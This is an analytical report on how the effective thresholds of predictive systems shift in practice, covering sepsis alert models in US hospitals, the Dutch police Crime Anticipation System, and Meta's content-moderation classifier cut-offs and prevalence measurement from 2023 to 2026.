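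Many hospitals try to reduce alert fatigue by muting further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommended this in their 2026 study because an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same silence, the AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing. False alerts are most common just after admission, and 72% of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours. A false alert on arrival can therefore silence the system during the hours when the patient is most likely to become septic. A manager who turns on muting changes which patients get attention, even though the alert cut-off stays at 25.

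### The same cut-off in a different hospital population

The same cut-off can produce very different false alarm rates in different groups of patients. At a cut-off of 25, version 2 flagged 32% of Boston patients over 69 who did not have sepsis, but less than 1% of those under 34. If younger and healthier patients stay away from a hospital, a larger share of its patients will be flagged, even if nothing else changes.

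American hospitals went through something like this in spring 2020, when they cancelled elective surgery and began admitting COVID-19 patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counts version 1's alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. It uses a cut-off of 6 throughout and counts at most one alert per patient per day.

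| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before and the third week after, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. The absence of elective patients explains only part of the rise in the share of patients flagged, from 9% to 21%. Even if none of those patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14%. The patients in the hospitals in April were also setting off more alerts than the patients in early March had.

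The extra alerts may have been correct, because these patients were sicker. The researchers counted the alerts but did not check their accuracy. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter by Finlayson, Singh and others, instead calls the alerts at Michigan spurious and attributes them to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it is later used on. COVID-19 causes fever without bacterial sepsis, so fever became weaker evidence of sepsis.

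The right response depends on which explanation is true, though both may be. If the patients were simply sicker, a score of 6 still meant the same thing, and the hospital was short of staff. If fever had become a weaker sign of sepsis, a score of 6 now represented less evidence, and the threshold had in effect become looser even though no one had changed it.

Nurses at Michigan reported that the volume of alerts felt untenable, and the committee switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. The hospital later turned version 1 back on and used it until adopting version 2 in late 2024.

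### Who notices when a threshold moves

Goshen Health, a US health system, keeps refining the logic of its sepsis alerts to catch true cases without issuing so many low-value alerts that clinicians stop trusting them, according to Infection Control Today (2026). Because staff know when they made each change, they can compare results before and after it. When circumstances shift the threshold without anyone deciding to change it, staff have no known date for that comparison and must first notice that the alerts have changed.

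The nurses at Michigan noticed the change because their workload rose sharply within weeks. A slow change would have been much harder to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model built from intensive-care records of 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019, before the pandemic, with the cut-off fixed at 10%. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in its own period. A nurse would be unlikely to notice that increase as it built up over most of a decade. Researchers could measure it because they had records from both periods.

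Nurses' complaints also reveal drift only when it causes too many alerts. If a software update made the model score everyone too low, there would be fewer alerts and staff might well be pleased. Finlayson and his co-authors therefore divide the work between clinicians, who should report predictions that disagree with their own judgment, and a governance committee, which should monitor the model's inputs and outputs, especially after changes to the records software. Allegheny County's experience supports that division, since its screeners corrected many wrong scores without realising that a database fault was producing them.

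A hospital that notices a problem with Epic's sepsis model has no obvious way to warn other hospitals. The model did not need review by the Food and Drug Administration, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that no formal system tracks its performance across hospitals.

### The nurses who ran Sepsis Watch

Duke University's health system built its own model, Sepsis Watch, and introduced it in the emergency department in November 2018. The software takes new data from patients' records every five minutes and analyses 86 variables, according to Duke Health. An iPad app shows patients at medium or high risk and those who already meet the criteria for sepsis. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, and Elizabeth Anne Watkins spent two years studying how staff made it work, and published the results in a 2020 report,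 *Repairing Innovation*.

Emergency doctors had no time to watch another app, so Duke gave the job to its rapid response nurses, who already monitored patients across the hospital. The nurse reviewed a flagged patient's record, then called the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge. Together they decided whether to dismiss the alert, keep watching the patient or start treatment. This reversed the usual chain of command, and the nurses often had never met the doctors they called. In *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, Hao quotes one nurse who remembered thinking, "We are going to call ED attendings?"

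Some doctors found the nurses' calls about sepsis alerts a nuisance. They saw few sepsis deaths and were busy with broken bones and psychiatric emergencies. Others asked why the model had flagged a patient, and the nurses could not explain. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," the nurse Dina Sarro says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*.

The nurses learned to present the warnings in ways that doctors would accept. They drew on their clinical knowledge and asked doctors how they were doing to judge their mood before mentioning a risk score, according to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*. Head nurses held pizza parties to win over their colleagues, and project leaders regularly sent results to senior clinicians, who then helped remove obstacles.

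Elish and Watkins call all this "repair work" because someone had to mend the working relationships that the new tool had disrupted. They found that this work was often hidden and undervalued, and a log of scores and treatments would record little of it.

Some of the repair work also changed when an alert reached a doctor. Hao reports that the nurses decided to call once a day, when doctors were least busy, about several high-risk patients. This made doctors more willing to listen, but a patient flagged just after the call could wait many hours unless the nurse made an exception, and delay is dangerous in sepsis. The nurses' rule about timing was not in the model's settings.

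Managers and clinicians at Duke told Hao that Sepsis Watch had greatly reduced deaths from sepsis. This evidence is anecdotal and cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of having experienced nurses look for sepsis every day. Elish credits the tool's success to its design for a single emergency department and to the staff's part in developing it. If another hospital installed the same software at the same cut-off but sent the alerts straight to doctors, it would lose the nurses' screening and persuasion, and its doctors would probably act on fewer alerts. Police departments using crime predictions have also given this screening and persuasion to intermediaries.

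## Crime prediction in police departments

Predictive policing uses statistical models to estimate where crime is likely to happen, or who is likely to commit it, so that police can decide where to send officers. When a prediction is wrong, police either patrol a street where nothing was going to happen (a false positive) or leave a street unwatched on the night of a burglary (a false negative). Police often cannot tell which mistakes they have made, because after a quiet shift nobody knows whether the patrol deterred burglars or none were coming.

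The Dutch police built their own model, the Crime Anticipation System (CAS). When they extended it nationwide in 2019, the Netherlands became the first country to use predictive policing on a national scale, according to *Predictive policing*, a paper on two Dutch systems. Office staff called intelligence officers passed the model's predictions to the managers who assigned patrols. Over several years, these officers stopped relaying the predictions and began to give their own advice.

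The evidence comes from Waardenburg's *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021), an ethnography of a police station in a large Dutch city. From October 2016 to April 2019, she observed the intelligence officers for 565 hours, joined in their work and carried out 33 formal interviews. She later published the study with Huysman and Sergeeva as *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2022).

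### How the model made its map

Three data scientists started the project in 2012. National managers could have bought the American system PredPol, but with an in-house model the police did not have to share sensitive data and could choose the variables themselves. To prevent profiling, they left out data about individuals.

CAS divided the country into squares with sides of 125 metres. For each square, the data scientists took three years of records at two-week intervals and noted whether a particular crime, such as burglary, had followed within two weeks. They predicted this from 28 variables about past crime, such as the time since the last burglary, and 19 about the residents, such as the number of one-parent households. A logistic regression turned the variables into a probability, and thresholds determined which squares appeared on a map and how dark they were. The software produced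 new maps every week.

The police tested CAS in five cities in 2015. Evaluators from the police academy then recommended that intelligence officers update the predictions, add local information and work out why each crime was likely. Until then, these officers had mostly looked things up in databases for their colleagues. The job had low status and required no knowledge of technology or police work. The data scientists did not think the officers needed to understand the model, and one said that "they just get the maps".

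### From relaying predictions to replacing them

Waardenburg describes three roles that the intelligence officers took on in turn: messenger, interpreter and curator.

As messengers, they copied the map into a Word document, choosing 42 time slots from a menu for each of four crime types. They were afraid to leave out a prediction that might come true, so they passed on everything, an average of 28 time slots and 56 locations a week. The managers found the list too long and wanted to know what the predictions were based on.

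The officers then tried to interpret the predictions. They printed them out and asked police officers what they knew about the locks, street lighting and residents in each area. Managers told them to keep the advice short and concrete, so they cut the list to five time slots and two locations. They dropped burglary predictions if there had been no burglaries the week before. They also added explanations, such as old locks or student housing, without knowing whether these had anything to do with the model's prediction.

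These edits changed the tool a great deal, although the model stayed the same. The data scientists' thresholds still put about 56 locations on the map, but managers now received only two, a large threshold drift. The rule about the previous week also removed the predictions most likely to be new to managers, who could see for themselves where burglars had just been.

The scope also widened to include individuals. The designers had kept them out of the data to prevent profiling, but managers asked the intelligence officers to "dare" to add suspects, and they did. In 2026 the Dutch justice minister told parliament that the output of CAS concerned areas and never persons (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)*, 2026). That was true of the model, but the advice managers received at this station could include a suspect's name.

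In the last stage, the officers became curators, who chose what managers would see. They had their local IT desk build an Excel tool for labelling and searching police reports, which showed past patterns but made no predictions. An officer whom Waardenburg calls Wendy explained that they would spot a problem themselves and then check whether the CAS predictions matched. Eventually, she said, "We don't refer to CAS anymore." The officers' advice to managers shrank to a single slide with no source given. Duke's nurses also chose when and how to pass on sepsis alerts, but those alerts still came from the model.

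### What managers, developers and patrol officers believed

The managers thought they were using CAS, and one told Waardenburg that thanks to it, officers were no longer driving around in circles. The head of the intelligence department told his staff not to tell managers which tools they chose, because managers "just need a clear recommendation". At meetings, managers looked at their phones during the explanations and then usually followed the advice.

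While the intelligence officers were still acting as interpreters, burglaries at the station fell by 47% in a year. The station won a national award for the largest reduction, and its managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm. Waardenburg points out that criminals may have been moving to cybercrime. The station with the largest fall will also tend to have had some luck. Even if the officers' advice helped, they had discarded or rewritten most of the predictions before giving it, so the fall is weak evidence that the model worked.

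The data scientists worked in another building, met the intelligence officers about twice a year and rarely spoke to police managers. They believed the officers were adding local detail to the predictions. The lead developer eventually said, "we let it go now", because the stations knew most about local crime.

There is less evidence about patrol officers, five of whom gave interviews. One said they used to hear only that burglary was more likely in some area, and might drive past. Now they had to report at the end of the shift that they had been there, even if they had seen nothing. Managers were therefore enforcing the advice more strictly while it was departing further from the model's predictions. According to Waardenburg, only the intelligence officers knew that they had replaced those predictions.

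The intelligence officers could do this without understanding the model because nobody else could compare their advice with the map. The data scientists did not see the slides, and the managers did not look at the map. The officers could also search the police databases for a plausible reason to send a patrol somewhere. Bad advice was unlikely to expose them, because a patrol that found nothing looked like a success.

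### Whether the model was really a black box

Waardenburg argues that the officers replaced the predictions because the model was opaque. They had asked the data scientists for a tool that would show the reasons for each prediction, and Wendy said that even the top three variables would help. The data scientists answered that the algorithm could not easily display this and sent a list of all the variables instead.

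This answer is hard to accept for a logistic regression, which is one of the easiest models to inspect. If $p$ is the probability of a burglary in a square and $x_1$ to $x_{47}$ are the variables, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_{47} x_{47}.$$

The difference between one square's score and the average square's score is a sum of 47 terms of the form $\beta_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is a variable's coefficient, $x_i$ is its value for that square, and $\bar{x}_i$ is its average value. A short program could have listed the three largest terms. Weekly retraining would change the coefficients, but the formula would stay the same.

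Such a list would have been imperfect because many of the variables overlap, so the model's division of credit among them is somewhat arbitrary, and because a variable that raises the score does not necessarily cause crime. Fred, an intelligence officer who wanted to know what each prediction was based on, could still have used the list to decide what to suggest. He would suggest a patrol if the prediction came from past burglaries, or warning residents to improve their locks if it came from the wealth of the area.

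The data scientists also dismissed two specific complaints. When people come home to find they have been burgled, the police report gives a range of possible times, such as 08:00 to 18:00. The intelligence officers worked out that CAS seemed to use only the start of the range, which would explain why it predicted so many burglaries in the morning. They proposed another method, and the data scientists replied that theirs was the "only scientifically proven" one. The methods could have been tested on burglaries with a known time. The officers also reported that CAS predicted car break-ins in a place where cars were not allowed, and the lead developer insisted that it was a car park.

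The model was therefore opaque to the intelligence officers partly because its developers were far away and did not take their questions seriously. But a better explanation of each prediction might not have saved the model. The managers did not want explanations, and the intelligence officers had come to trust their own databases more because these covered sources CAS did not use.

### Resistance and displaced discretion

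The intelligence officers gained status from working with CAS, and one described them as partners of the managers. Many others see a predictive tool as a threat. Brayne and Christin (2021), in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, combined fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. Brayne studied the Los Angeles Police Department, where she had observed and interviewed 75 officers and civilian employees for an earlier article (Brayne, 2017). In *Algorithms in practice* (2017), Christin had already compared legal professionals with web journalists and found a gap in both settings between what algorithms were meant to do and what they did.

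Brayne and Christin found similar resentment in the police department and the court. Staff feared deskilling, where the tool takes over the part of the job that requires their judgment, and feared that managers would use the technology to watch them more closely. Some responded by foot-dragging, which meant using the tool as little and as late as they could. Others obscured the data, which makes it harder for managers to use the records against them.

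Brayne and Christin mainly conclude that predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of the organisation, where it is harder to hold anyone accountable, rather than removing it. Pretrial officers who fill in bail scores have this kind of discretion, as did the Dutch intelligence officers. Managers at the station nearly always followed their advice, so a count of overrides would have made the tool look highly influential when the intelligence officers were barely using it.

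Egbert and Leese's *Criminal Futures* (2020), based on three years of research in Germany and Switzerland, reports that police analysts adjusted settings, corrected inputs and overruled predictions. Earlier studies of probation and similar work in Britain and Canada found that staff chose inputs to get a score that matched their own view, sometimes to avoid what they saw as racial bias. Using discretion in this way can correct a tool's mistakes, but it can also hide mistakes made by the staff.

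Staff may find it harder to set a tool aside when their superiors can see its output. For *Algorithmic policing*, Marciniak (2022) interviewed seven officers in an English force that scores every suspect and convicted offender in its database. The score is the person's risk of reoffending multiplied by the total harm of their past offences. Murder counts as 100 and burglary as 40, so ten burglaries add as much as four murders. Senior officers referred to the scores in meetings about resources. Officers still filtered the list by their own criteria and defended priorities that the scores did not reflect, but they worried about being held accountable if they ignored a score and something went wrong.

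Dutch managers never looked at the map, so the intelligence officers did not have that worry. The two forces differ in many other ways. The English interviewees were mostly early adopters or heavy users of the software, and Marciniak does not present them as typical.

### What fieldwork can and cannot show

Police records alone would have given a misleading picture of the Dutch station. They would have shown a model that ran every week, managers who sent out patrols and a sharp fall in burglaries. Someone had to sit beside the intelligence officers to learn that the advice no longer came from the model. Police records are often even less complete. When Gizmodo investigated PredPol, only one of 38 police agencies supplied more than a few days of data on when officers were in the predicted areas, and that data was sparse.

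Waardenburg studied one station, but she also attended 14 regional and national gatherings of intelligence officers. Towards the end of her fieldwork, the officers there agreed that they needed to substitute the predictions. The practice was therefore probably not unique to her station, but the meetings don't show how many stations did it or how often.

Observation also cannot show whether the officers' advice was better than the model's. To find out, the police could have saved the locations each recommended every week and compared them with later burglaries. Patrols might prevent some burglaries and make good advice look wrong, so the police would also have had to choose at random which of the locations to patrol.

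Access also limits what ethnographers learn. Brayne needed a senior officer's approval to study the Los Angeles police, and sworn officers told her less in formal interviews than civilian analysts did, according to a book review on the LSE Impact Blog (2020). *Paper vs. practice*, a study of data professionals in the Dutch public sector, draws on 94 sets of field notes from municipalities and only three from the police. Waardenburg had unusually good access, partly because she helped with the work. She taught new intelligence officers how to use CAS, so she was not a detached observer of its use.

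The police stopped using CAS in December 2025. It had used neighbourhood statistics until 2022, but the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* (2025) lists only two inputs: the number of recent crimes in or near a square and the number of known suspects living nearby. The justice minister told the Tweede Kamer that CAS had helped several police teams, but that its exact operational value was unclear and fixing its shortcomings would take more effort than it was worth. If other stations also replaced the predictions without telling anyone, ten years of use could have revealed little about that value.

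## Meta's content classifiers, 2023 to 2026

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses classifiers to score how likely posts and comments are to break its rules on subjects such as hate speech, bullying and graphic violence. Depending on the score, the system removes the item, hides it or leaves it alone. It can mistakenly remove or hide an item that broke no rule (a false positive) or leave up one that did, such as a threat or a gruesome video (a false negative).

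Meta lowered its classifiers' cut-offs for one war in October 2023 and announced higher ones in January 2025. Its managers made these changes themselves, whereas intelligence officers at the Dutch police station replaced a model's predictions without telling their managers. Outsiders know a good deal about Meta's changes because journalists, an appeals body and the company have all published figures.

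### Lower cut-offs after 7 October

Hamas led an attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 that killed about 1,200 people, and Israel began a military campaign in Gaza. Instagram comments from Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories rose five- to tenfold, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. That investigation, *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023), describes how managers made the filters that hide hateful comments stricter. Hateful comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories, so Meta made the filters stricter again, but only there.

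In December 2023, Senator Warren's office repeated the Journal's numbers in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. If the scores are accurate probabilities, Elkan's rule gives the relative weight that each cut-off places on the two errors.

| Comments covered | Score needed to hide a comment | What the cut-off implies |
|---|---|---|
| Normal practice | 80% | Wrongly hiding a comment is 4 times as bad as missing a violation |
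| Much of the Middle East, after 7 October | 40% | A miss is 1.5 times as bad as wrongly hiding a comment |
| Palestinian territories, soon afterwards | 25% | A miss is 3 times as bad as wrongly hiding a comment |

For Palestinian users, the weight of a missed violation relative to a wrongly hidden comment therefore rose twelvefold within about two weeks. The last step affected only comments that scored between 25% and 40%, most of which broke no rule by the classifier's estimate.

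A Meta spokesperson told the Journal that more of the comments from the Palestinian territories violated the rules, so the company needed a lower threshold there to get the same results as elsewhere. A higher rate of violations isn't enough to justify a lower threshold, because a well-calibrated classifier would already give those comments higher scores. A better argument would be that the scores were too low. Meta's tools performed poorly on the Palestinian dialect of Arabic, and a comment scored at 25% may have been more likely than that to violate the rules. But a classifier that is inaccurate on a dialect will also give some harmless comments high scores, and a lower threshold hides more of them. Meta could have investigated this by asking speakers of the dialect to label a few hundred comments that scored between 25% and 40%.

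Staff objected in an internal forum for Muslim employees. "What we're saying and what we're doing seem completely opposed at the moment," one wrote. Meta had publicly promised to apply its rules equally around the world. The managers were aiming for an equal amount of visible abuse in each region, while the objectors wanted Meta to require the same evidence before hiding anyone's comment. A company usually can't achieve both when regions differ in how much abuse people post or in how accurate the classifier is in their language.

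### An appeal that no person read

Meta created the Oversight Board to hear appeals against its decisions about individual posts, and must follow the Board's rulings on them. The Board's December 2023 decisions in two cases about the war give the clearest account of how the lower thresholds worked for posts.

According to the Oversight Board, Meta lowered the confidence its classifiers needed to remove content under its policies on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. The change applied to content from Israel and Gaza in every language. The Board gave no percentages, and it was describing the removal of posts, while the Journal's figures are for hiding comments. Meta called the measures temporary but had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December, more than two months after the attack.

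The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision concerns an Instagram video from the second week of November. It showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza City, with a caption condemning the attack. A classifier removed it under the rule on graphic violence, which banned videos showing internal organs outside medical settings. The user appealed, but Meta's system automatically rejected the appeal because the classifiers' confidence score for the violation was high, and nobody at Meta looked at the video at either stage.

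Meta concluded only after the Board chose the case that it couldn't tell whether any organs were visible. The company also said that even if they were, the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user had posted it to raise awareness. The policy made this exception based on the user's purpose, but the Board found that the automated systems did not seem to be set up to add a warning screen in such cases.

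Deciding an appeal by a classifier's score gives little protection against that classifier's mistakes, because it will probably make the same mistake again. Lower thresholds make this worse by sending more doubtful removals to appeal. The Board suggested that the lower threshold may have contributed to the mistake in the Al-Shifa case, but this is uncertain, because if the classifier's confidence was high enough to reject an appeal, it may also have been high enough to remove the video under September's higher threshold. The case is stronger evidence about the lack of human review than about the threshold.

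When Meta removes content, it normally adds a "strike" to the user's record, and several strikes can lead to a suspension. During the crisis, Meta withheld strikes when it automatically removed copies of videos that its staff had already judged to be violations. A milder penalty justifies acting on weaker evidence. The Board agreed that withholding strikes helped, but found that it was not enough to protect people's ability to share content about possible human-rights abuses and violations of the laws of war.

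Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) documented 1,050 cases from October and November in which Facebook or Instagram suppressed peaceful posts about the war. All but one of the posts supported Palestinians. In more than 300 cases, users showed that they had been unable to appeal. Human Rights Watch had publicly asked for examples and warned that the cases did not represent the overall pattern. They came from more than 60 countries and were mostly in English, so the regional cut-offs can't explain most of them. The organisation blamed automation, vague rules on praising dangerous organisations, inconsistent exceptions and apparent deference to government requests.

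### Higher cut-offs in January 2025

By late 2024, Meta was facing pressure from Donald Trump's incoming administration, which was scrutinising social media companies for alleged bias against conservatives. In December the company admitted that its error rates could be "too high", according to The National News Desk's *Meta says it's moderating too harshly* (2024).

In a video the following month, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would tune its filters to need "much higher confidence" before taking content down. He said the filters would focus on illegal content and severe violations, and Meta would act on lesser violations only after someone reported them. He called this a tradeoff and said, "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

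The announcement combined higher cut-offs with waiting for user reports. If the cut-off rises from 80% to 95%, for example, the classifier can still act alone when its score is very high. If it has to wait for a report, even a score of 99% has no effect until a user complains. Waiting for reports works tolerably when the target of the abuse sees it and knows how to report it, but badly in a private group whose members all enjoy the abuse.

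The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed part of this, with reservations. It was encouraged that Meta had recognised how many mistakes its automated systems made, and hoped the looser restrictions would apply to everyone and not only to popular political subjects in the United States (EFF, 2025).

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company audited its automated systems and turned off those that made too many mistakes. It gave other classifiers more signals, raised thresholds, and in some cases added layers of review before removing content. Outsiders can't separate the effects of these steps because Meta took them all in the same few months.

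### What "fewer mistakes" measured

Meta estimated that in December 2024, when it was removing millions of items a day, one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. The estimate, which excluded large spam attacks, implies a precision of 80% to 90%. Meta said that by the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%, measured weekly.

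A company can make fewer mistakes by judging content better or by removing less of it. If it stopped half its removals at random, it would halve both its mistakes and its correct removals, and its precision would stay the same. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* cites figures from Meta's transparency reports that show automatic removals of harmful content falling from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after. That count can cover only some of Meta's policies, since the company was removing millions of items every day.

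Those figures allow a rough estimate of how many correct automatic removals Meta lost. If as many as two in ten of the earlier removals were wrong, 28 million were right. After the change there were only 17.2 million automatic removals, so even if all of them were correct, the loss was at least 10.8 million. The estimate assumes that the December error rate applied to these policies, that people posted as much forbidden material as before, and that the rules stayed the same. If the rules became more permissive, some of the 10.8 million would no longer count as violations. User reports made up little of the difference, rising from 3 million to 3.5 million.

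Meta first published its worldwide precision in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was still a mistake. This is at most a modest change from the estimate for December 2024, since Facebook's figure is just above the top of the earlier range and Instagram's may be within it. The large reduction in mistakes in the United States can still be right, because Meta began its changes there and because the number of mistakes falls faster than the error rate when removals are also falling.

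The company also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted during the quarter. This rate is far lower than one in ten only because it is a share of all posts, including the harmless ones that no classifier flagged. People posted hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million.

None of these numbers measures recall. A company can reach very high precision by removing only the most blatant violations. To show that it had not done this, Meta relied on prevalence, its estimate of the share of content views in which the content broke its rules.

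### Threats against politicians

The best-known evidence against Meta's account is *Safety Off*, a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit. WIRED covered it in June 2026. CCDH collected almost 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, 50 from each party, in the six months before and the six months after the January 2025 announcement. It used OpenAI's language models to classify the comments.

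Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) reports that abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000. But the sample also grew, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million comments. The last two columns of the table correct for this.

| | Comments before | Comments after | Before, per 10,000 comments | After, per 10,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
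| Hate | 6,900 | more than 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |
| All abuse | 24,000 | 78,000 | 109 | 139 |

Threats quadrupled in number, but their share of comments rose by only about two-thirds, and bullying's share didn't rise. The count matters to a politician who receives four times as many death threats, even if supporters are also writing more, but someone who wants to know what the classifiers did needs the share.

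At about the same time, Meta also stopped limiting political content in users' feeds and began to recommend it more, which probably explains much of the growth in comments. Iyer (2025), in *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation*, had predicted that changes to the feed would probably matter more than the changes to moderation. The feed changes could also have raised the share of comments that were abusive, by showing politicians' posts to more people who disliked them. CCDH had no comparison group that got the new feed but kept the old filters, so its figures don't separate the effects of the feed changes from those of the filter changes.

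A study by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a Jewish civil rights organisation, has the same weakness. JNS's *Spike in Jew hatred towards Jewish lawmakers due to new Meta policy* reports that antisemitic comments aimed at the 30 Jewish members of Congress rose from 6.5 to 29.9 a day after 4 February 2025. These are counts, so they would rise with the total number of comments even if the tone stayed the same. Politics may also have become more hostile everywhere. Christopher's *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech* reports that calls for violence against candidates rose fivefold on X, a rival platform, before the midterm elections of November 2026. But X had cut its own moderation some years before, so politics may not be the only cause of that rise.

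CCDH's labels contain errors as well. Its manual checks found the AI classification about 79% accurate. This probably means that people agreed with about four in five of the comments the models had flagged. It can't mean that 21% of all the labels were wrong, because that would be more than a million comments in the second period alone, and the models labelled only 78,000 of that period's comments abusive. If people did agree with about four in five, the true number of threats in the second period might be nearer 6,000 than 7,600. The fourfold rise would still hold as long as the models were equally unreliable in both periods.

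Meta replied to WIRED that the prevalence of hate speech had stayed stable throughout 2025, and it questioned the report's conclusions. The two sets of findings are compatible, because prevalence is an average over everything people view. If each of the 7,600 threats had received 1,000 views, they would total 7.6 million views, which is less than 0.01% of even 100 billion views. Abuse of a few hundred public figures could therefore increase many times over without noticeably changing the average. Prevalence also weights all views equally, so a view of a death threat counts the same as a view of a holiday photograph.

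Many of the comments that CCDH highlighted reportedly disappeared from Facebook shortly before the study came out. WIRED had sent Meta examples. If Meta removed the comments, it presumably agreed that they broke its rules, which would make them false negatives rather than speech it had decided to allow.

The groups behind a survey of Facebook and Instagram users disputed Meta's view that the January changes had little effect. They said this view did not match users' experience of targeted hate and harassment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Harmful content surges on Meta platforms after policy rollbacks, report says*. Meta declined to comment on the survey.

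### When retraining reviewers changes the measurement

To measure prevalence, Meta takes a sample of content and has people label it. The result therefore depends on how the reviewers label as well as on what is on the platform. Let $\pi$ be the true share of views that show a violation, $s$ the share of violations that reviewers recognise, and $f$ the share of harmless views that they wrongly label as violations. The measured prevalence is

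$$m = \pi s + (1-\pi)f.$$

If 100 of every 100,000 views show a violation, and reviewers recognise 60 of them and never mislabel a harmless view, measured prevalence is 0.06%. If better training helps them recognise 90, measured prevalence rises to 0.09%, although users see no more violations than before. It would also rise to about 0.09% if reviewers still recognised only 60 violations but became slightly too strict and wrongly labelled 3 in every 10,000 harmless views. Because violations are so rare, small changes in labelling can affect measured prevalence more than large changes in what people post.

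In the third quarter of 2025, measured prevalence rose for nudity and graphic violence on both Facebook and Instagram, and for bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed most of this to better training and new workflows for reviewers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the same explanation for nudity on Instagram in the fourth quarter, when measured prevalence rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%.

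Graphic violence on Facebook is harder to interpret, because the classifiers and the reviewers both changed.

| Quarter | Measured prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Second of 2025 | Higher again | The changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly reviewers' training and workflows |
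| Fourth of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |

The measure tripled in nine months, while each quarterly report described prevalence as broadly stable with a few exceptions. Meta said some of the rise was real. After the second quarter, the company took steps to counter it, including better guidance on enforcement, so the move towards leniency had gone further than its managers wanted. But nobody can calculate from these figures how much of the tripling came from looser classifiers and how much from reviewers spotting more violations.

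Training may also have affected the precision figures. If the people who label the prevalence samples also decide whether removals were correct, stricter labelling would lead them to count some removals as correct that they would previously have called mistakes. Measured precision would then rise even if the classifier stayed the same. Meta's first worldwide precision figures are from the quarter when it changed the training. In Allegheny County and in hospitals, researchers could at least compare scores with later events, such as a child's injury or a patient's organ failure. No later event can show whether a comment was bullying, because that depends on a definition and on the people who apply it.

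Statisticians commonly handle a break in a series by measuring one period with both the old and new methods. Meta could have its newly trained reviewers relabel a sample from late 2024 without knowing its date. Any difference from the original labels would come from the training, and the rest of the change in the series would be real.

Another break in the prevalence data is coming, because Meta says that AI tools will help measure prevalence in its next reports. The labels may well improve, since Meta found in early tests that language models did better than people in some policy areas. But Meta is also moving its enforcement to more advanced AI models, and if similar models do both jobs, they may miss the same content. If the enforcement model misclassifies a coded threat as a joke, the measuring model could make the same error, and the miss would appear in neither recall nor prevalence.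 Keeping some human labels in every sample would let Meta look for such cases.

In late 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta called a very brief period. As with the sepsis alerts at Michigan, a sharp rise in false alarms is easier to notice than a measurement standard that shifts a little every quarter.

### Who chooses the cut-off

According to reporting on the 2023 change, managers lowered the thresholds. Employees objected after the change took effect. In 2025, Zuckerberg announced the higher thresholds himself. Meta also said it would move moderation teams from California to Texas to counter a perception of liberal bias. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* pointed out that the company already had moderators in Texas, and that Zuckerberg, not the moderators, had set the policies.

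Practical limits can also determine what a classifier is allowed to do. The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* decision concerns a video of a woman begging Hamas kidnappers not to kill her. Meta at first removed all such footage, then decided to allow it when people shared it to condemn the attack or raise awareness. Distinguishing those posts from ones celebrating the attack requires human judgment, and Meta was unsure it had enough reviewers, so around 20 October it applied the exception only to accounts on its "cross-check" list, whose posts get extra review. It extended the exception to everyone else on 16 November. Until then, Meta might allow a video from a listed news organisation but remove the same video when a victim's cousin posted it. Meta did not announce the new rule until December.

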